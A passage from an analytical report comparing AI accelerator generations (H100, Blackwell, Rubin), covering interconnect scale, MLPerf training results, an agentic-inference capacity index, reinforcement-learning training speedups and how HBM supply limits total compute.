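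Sparse models benefit most, because they constantly send tokens between chips that hold different experts. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes much of Blackwell's advantage in inference to keeping this traffic inside the rack. The same traffic occurs in training. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, giving the whole cluster links as fast as those inside an H100 server raised the limit for efficient sparse runs tenfold. A 72-GPU rack provides only part of this benefit, because the connections between racks are still slower.

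Copper cables carry signals this fast for only a few meters, so larger groups need optical links, which Google and Huawei already use. Google's pods grew from 256 chips with TPU v2 to 4,096 with TPU v4, which added optical connections, and to 9,216 with Ironwood. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips. Google's pod sizes aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's numbers, because TPUs pass messages through neighboring chips, while any GPU in an NVL72 can reach any other at full speed.

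Nvidia's Rubin racks still have 72 GPUs and its larger groups are only planned, so customers can test only the jump from 8 to 72 GPUs on Nvidia hardware today. Huawei's systems of thousands of chips are also only planned.

### Measured effects on training

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. In the round published in November 2026, Rubin racks trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra racks, according to NVIDIA (2026). 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) reported that in the June round, Blackwell Ultra was up to 1.6 times as fast as the original Blackwell with the same number of GPUs. The article attributes the gain to denser 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit, but doesn't give separate figures for each.

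If both best cases applied to the same model, Rubin would train it 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 times as fast as the original Blackwell. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is 3.5 times as high, so faster arithmetic alone could account for the whole gain. The benchmark doesn't show that better memory and networks added anything more. They were probably still necessary for the gain, since a chip with Rubin's arithmetic and the older Blackwell's memory would have waited for data more often.

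Comparing unequal numbers of chips can mislead. In November, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, in 4.14 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). In June, the cloud company CoreWeave took 2.02 minutes with 8,192 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Multiplying GPUs by minutes makes each Rubin look 3.9 times as productive as a Blackwell Ultra, about twice Nvidia's best case.

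The other factor of two probably comes from the size of the cluster. If Rubin was at most twice as fast on this model, 1,024 Blackwell Ultras would have taken no more than 8.3 minutes, so using eight times as many made training only about four times as fast. A benchmark that lasts a few minutes exaggerates this loss of efficiency, because real runs use larger batches and give each chip more work. But it does show that better chips have an advantage beyond peak speed, because fewer of them have to work together.

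The gains in inference are much larger. The announcement of the training results, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), also reported a more than tenfold improvement in agentic inference per watt over the previous generation. Both figures come from Nvidia, which has an incentive to pick favorable cases, so its reporting only a twofold gain for training suggests that the typical training gain is no larger.

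### The Inference Performance Index

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models the same agentic work on every chip and expresses the results in units of Nvidia's GB300. A model doing agentic work takes many steps, such as reading files and running code, and its context grows with each step. Most of each request therefore comes from stored context, which takes up memory.

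On this index, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Nexithon Technologies also cites Epoch AI's comparison of two systems with the same Blackwell Ultra silicon. Each GPU has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a group of 72 as in a group of eight. This is the clearest available estimate of what the larger network adds by itself.

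Without that factor of 1.9, the GB300 would still have about 13 times the H100's capacity, with only 3.6 times as much memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth. Capacity grows faster than memory because a model's parameters take up a fixed amount of space, so all the extra memory goes to users' contexts. For example, a model that fills 500 GB leaves 140 GB free on eight H100s and about 1,800 GB on eight B300s, or 13 times as much.

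The best benchmark results show even larger gaps. SemiAnalysis measured up to 65 times as much output per GPU on a GB300 rack as on H100s, using 8-bit numbers on both. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's figures of 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. Epoch AI's figure of 25 is an estimate from a model, but it is lower than both.

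Li applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year. Over the same year, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of almost 1.8 came from better memory and networks, along with anything else that FLOP/s doesn't measure.

Some of this growth comes from replacing older chips, which can happen only once per generation. Suppose the world had only H100s and GB300s. Per unit of 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 has ten times the inference capacity of an H100. If GB300s went from 25% to 53% of total arithmetic, inference capacity per FLOP/s would rise by the observed factor of 1.8. Replacing the remaining H100s would add another factor of about 1.7, and further growth would then depend on the next generation of chips.

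### Training that relies on generated attempts

Reinforcement learning makes the index relevant to training, because the model has to generate the attempts from which it learns, and generating them is inference. Let *f* be the share of an H100 cluster's time that goes to generating attempts. If a new chip is *a* times as fast at the rest of training and *k* times as fast at generation, the whole run speeds up by

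**1 ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ a + f ÷ k).**

For a GB300, the estimate uses *a* = 2.5, from its arithmetic, and *k* = 25, from the index. With no generation (*f* = 0), the run is 2.5 times as fast. It is 4.5 times as fast at *f* = 50% and 8.9 times as fast at *f* = 80%. Developers don't usually disclose *f*, so it is hard to tell which case is closest to real runs.

In the formula for training compute, the extra gain appears as higher utilization. Utilization in pretraining is usually 40%, so it can rise by a factor of at most 2.5. Chips that generate text may use only a few percent of their peak, so their utilization could rise much more. A projection would miss this improvement if it counted only total peak FLOP/s or applied one utilization figure to the whole run.

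The value of 25 may be too high for training, though. Agent users want quick answers, while a training system can let thousands of attempts run slowly together, which suits older chips better. Two results from Nexithon Technologies for Rubin racks show this trade-off between speed and total output. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 for each. An attempt of 50,000 tokens would take 5 minutes at the faster speed and 26 minutes at the slower one, but the slower setting would produce 61 times as many tokens a second across all requests.

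If the advantage in generation were 10 times instead of 25, the run would still be 4 times as fast at *f* = 50% and 6.3 times as fast at 80%. The November round of MLPerf Training also included a reinforcement learning test, but Nvidia's headline for the round was "up to 2x". Either Rubin was no more than twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra on that test, or Nvidia had no Blackwell Ultra result to compare it with.

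### When better chips mean fewer chips

Larger packages and more memory use up inputs that are already in short supply. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, calls HBM the "most contested" kind of memory in an AI data center. If one input limits production, then

**total compute = (supply of that input ÷ amount per chip) × compute per chip.**

A better chip raises total compute only if its speed grows by a larger factor than its use of the scarce input. The table applies this to Nvidia's chips, with the total from H100s set to 1. The last column assumes that computing dies are the scarce input and that a new die is no harder to obtain than an old one.

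| | HBM per chip, relative to H100 | Total 16-bit compute from fixed HBM | Total 8-bit compute from fixed HBM | Total 16-bit compute from fixed number of dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackwell GB200 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Rubin | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

When memory is the limit, building B300s (Blackwell Ultra) instead of H100s reduces total arithmetic by 30%. The HBM needed for 10 million H100s would supply only 2.8 million B300s, which can do as much arithmetic as about 7 million H100s. Customers still want the B300 because, by Epoch AI's index, it provides 25 times as much agentic inference as an H100 with 3.6 times the memory, or about seven times as much for the same memory.

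Moving from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin is much better for training. Nvidia increased memory per GPU by only about 3%, while 16-bit speed rose 1.6-fold and 8-bit speed 3.5-fold. With the same supply of HBM, Rubin would therefore raise total compute about 1.55-fold at 16 bits and 3.4-fold at 8 bits. If HBM supply also grew 1.6-fold during a one-year switch, total 16-bit compute would rise 2.5-fold. Rubin Ultra, as Nvidia announced it, would have twice Rubin's dies but more than three times its memory, so if the dies were equally fast, a fixed supply of HBM would yield about 40% less compute than Rubin would.

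A faster chip gets more total computing power from a fixed amount of packaging area only if its speed grows by more than the area of its package. Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it has twice as many computing dies and more memory, so the gain is probably small. Rubin has two dies like Blackwell and should need a similar area, so most of its 1.6-fold speedup over Blackwell would be a net gain.

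At 16 bits, the hundredfold run would need about 1.2 billion GB of HBM on H100s and 1.1 billion GB on Rubins, so better chips would save little memory. At 8 bits, it would need 0.58 billion GB on H100s and 0.25 billion GB on Rubins. The thousandfold run would need ten times as much in each case. So far, most of the saving in memory comes from lower precision, and only part of that saving requires a new chip.

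Pretraining doesn't need most of this capacity. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scaled up for the hundredfold run, would have about 117 trillion parameters. Training typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, gradients and related records, so one copy of this model would need 1.9 million GB. The H100s in the hundredfold run would have about 600 times that much memory. They would also have to store intermediate results and extra copies. Even so, a designer who cared only about pretraining could probably use less HBM per chip and make more chips, although removing memory stacks also reduces bandwidth.

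Some chips avoid HBM by keeping data in memory on the computing die. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists Cerebras's wafer-sized chip and Groq's LPU among the designs in use, and notes that OpenAI runs models on Cerebras hardware. These chips shift demand from memory plants to logic fabs, since on-die memory takes up silicon that could hold arithmetic circuits.

For a run that includes reinforcement learning, the choice between more H100s and fewer B300s depends on how much time goes to generating attempts. If memory is the limit, a developer gets one B300 for every 3.6 H100s, so each B300 must be at least 3.6 times as fast as an H100 over the whole run. By the formula above, B300s reach that speed when generation takes up about 34% of the H100s' time, or about 41% if a B300 generates 10 times as fast as an H100 instead of 25 times. Below that share, the same memory would train the model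 faster in H100s.
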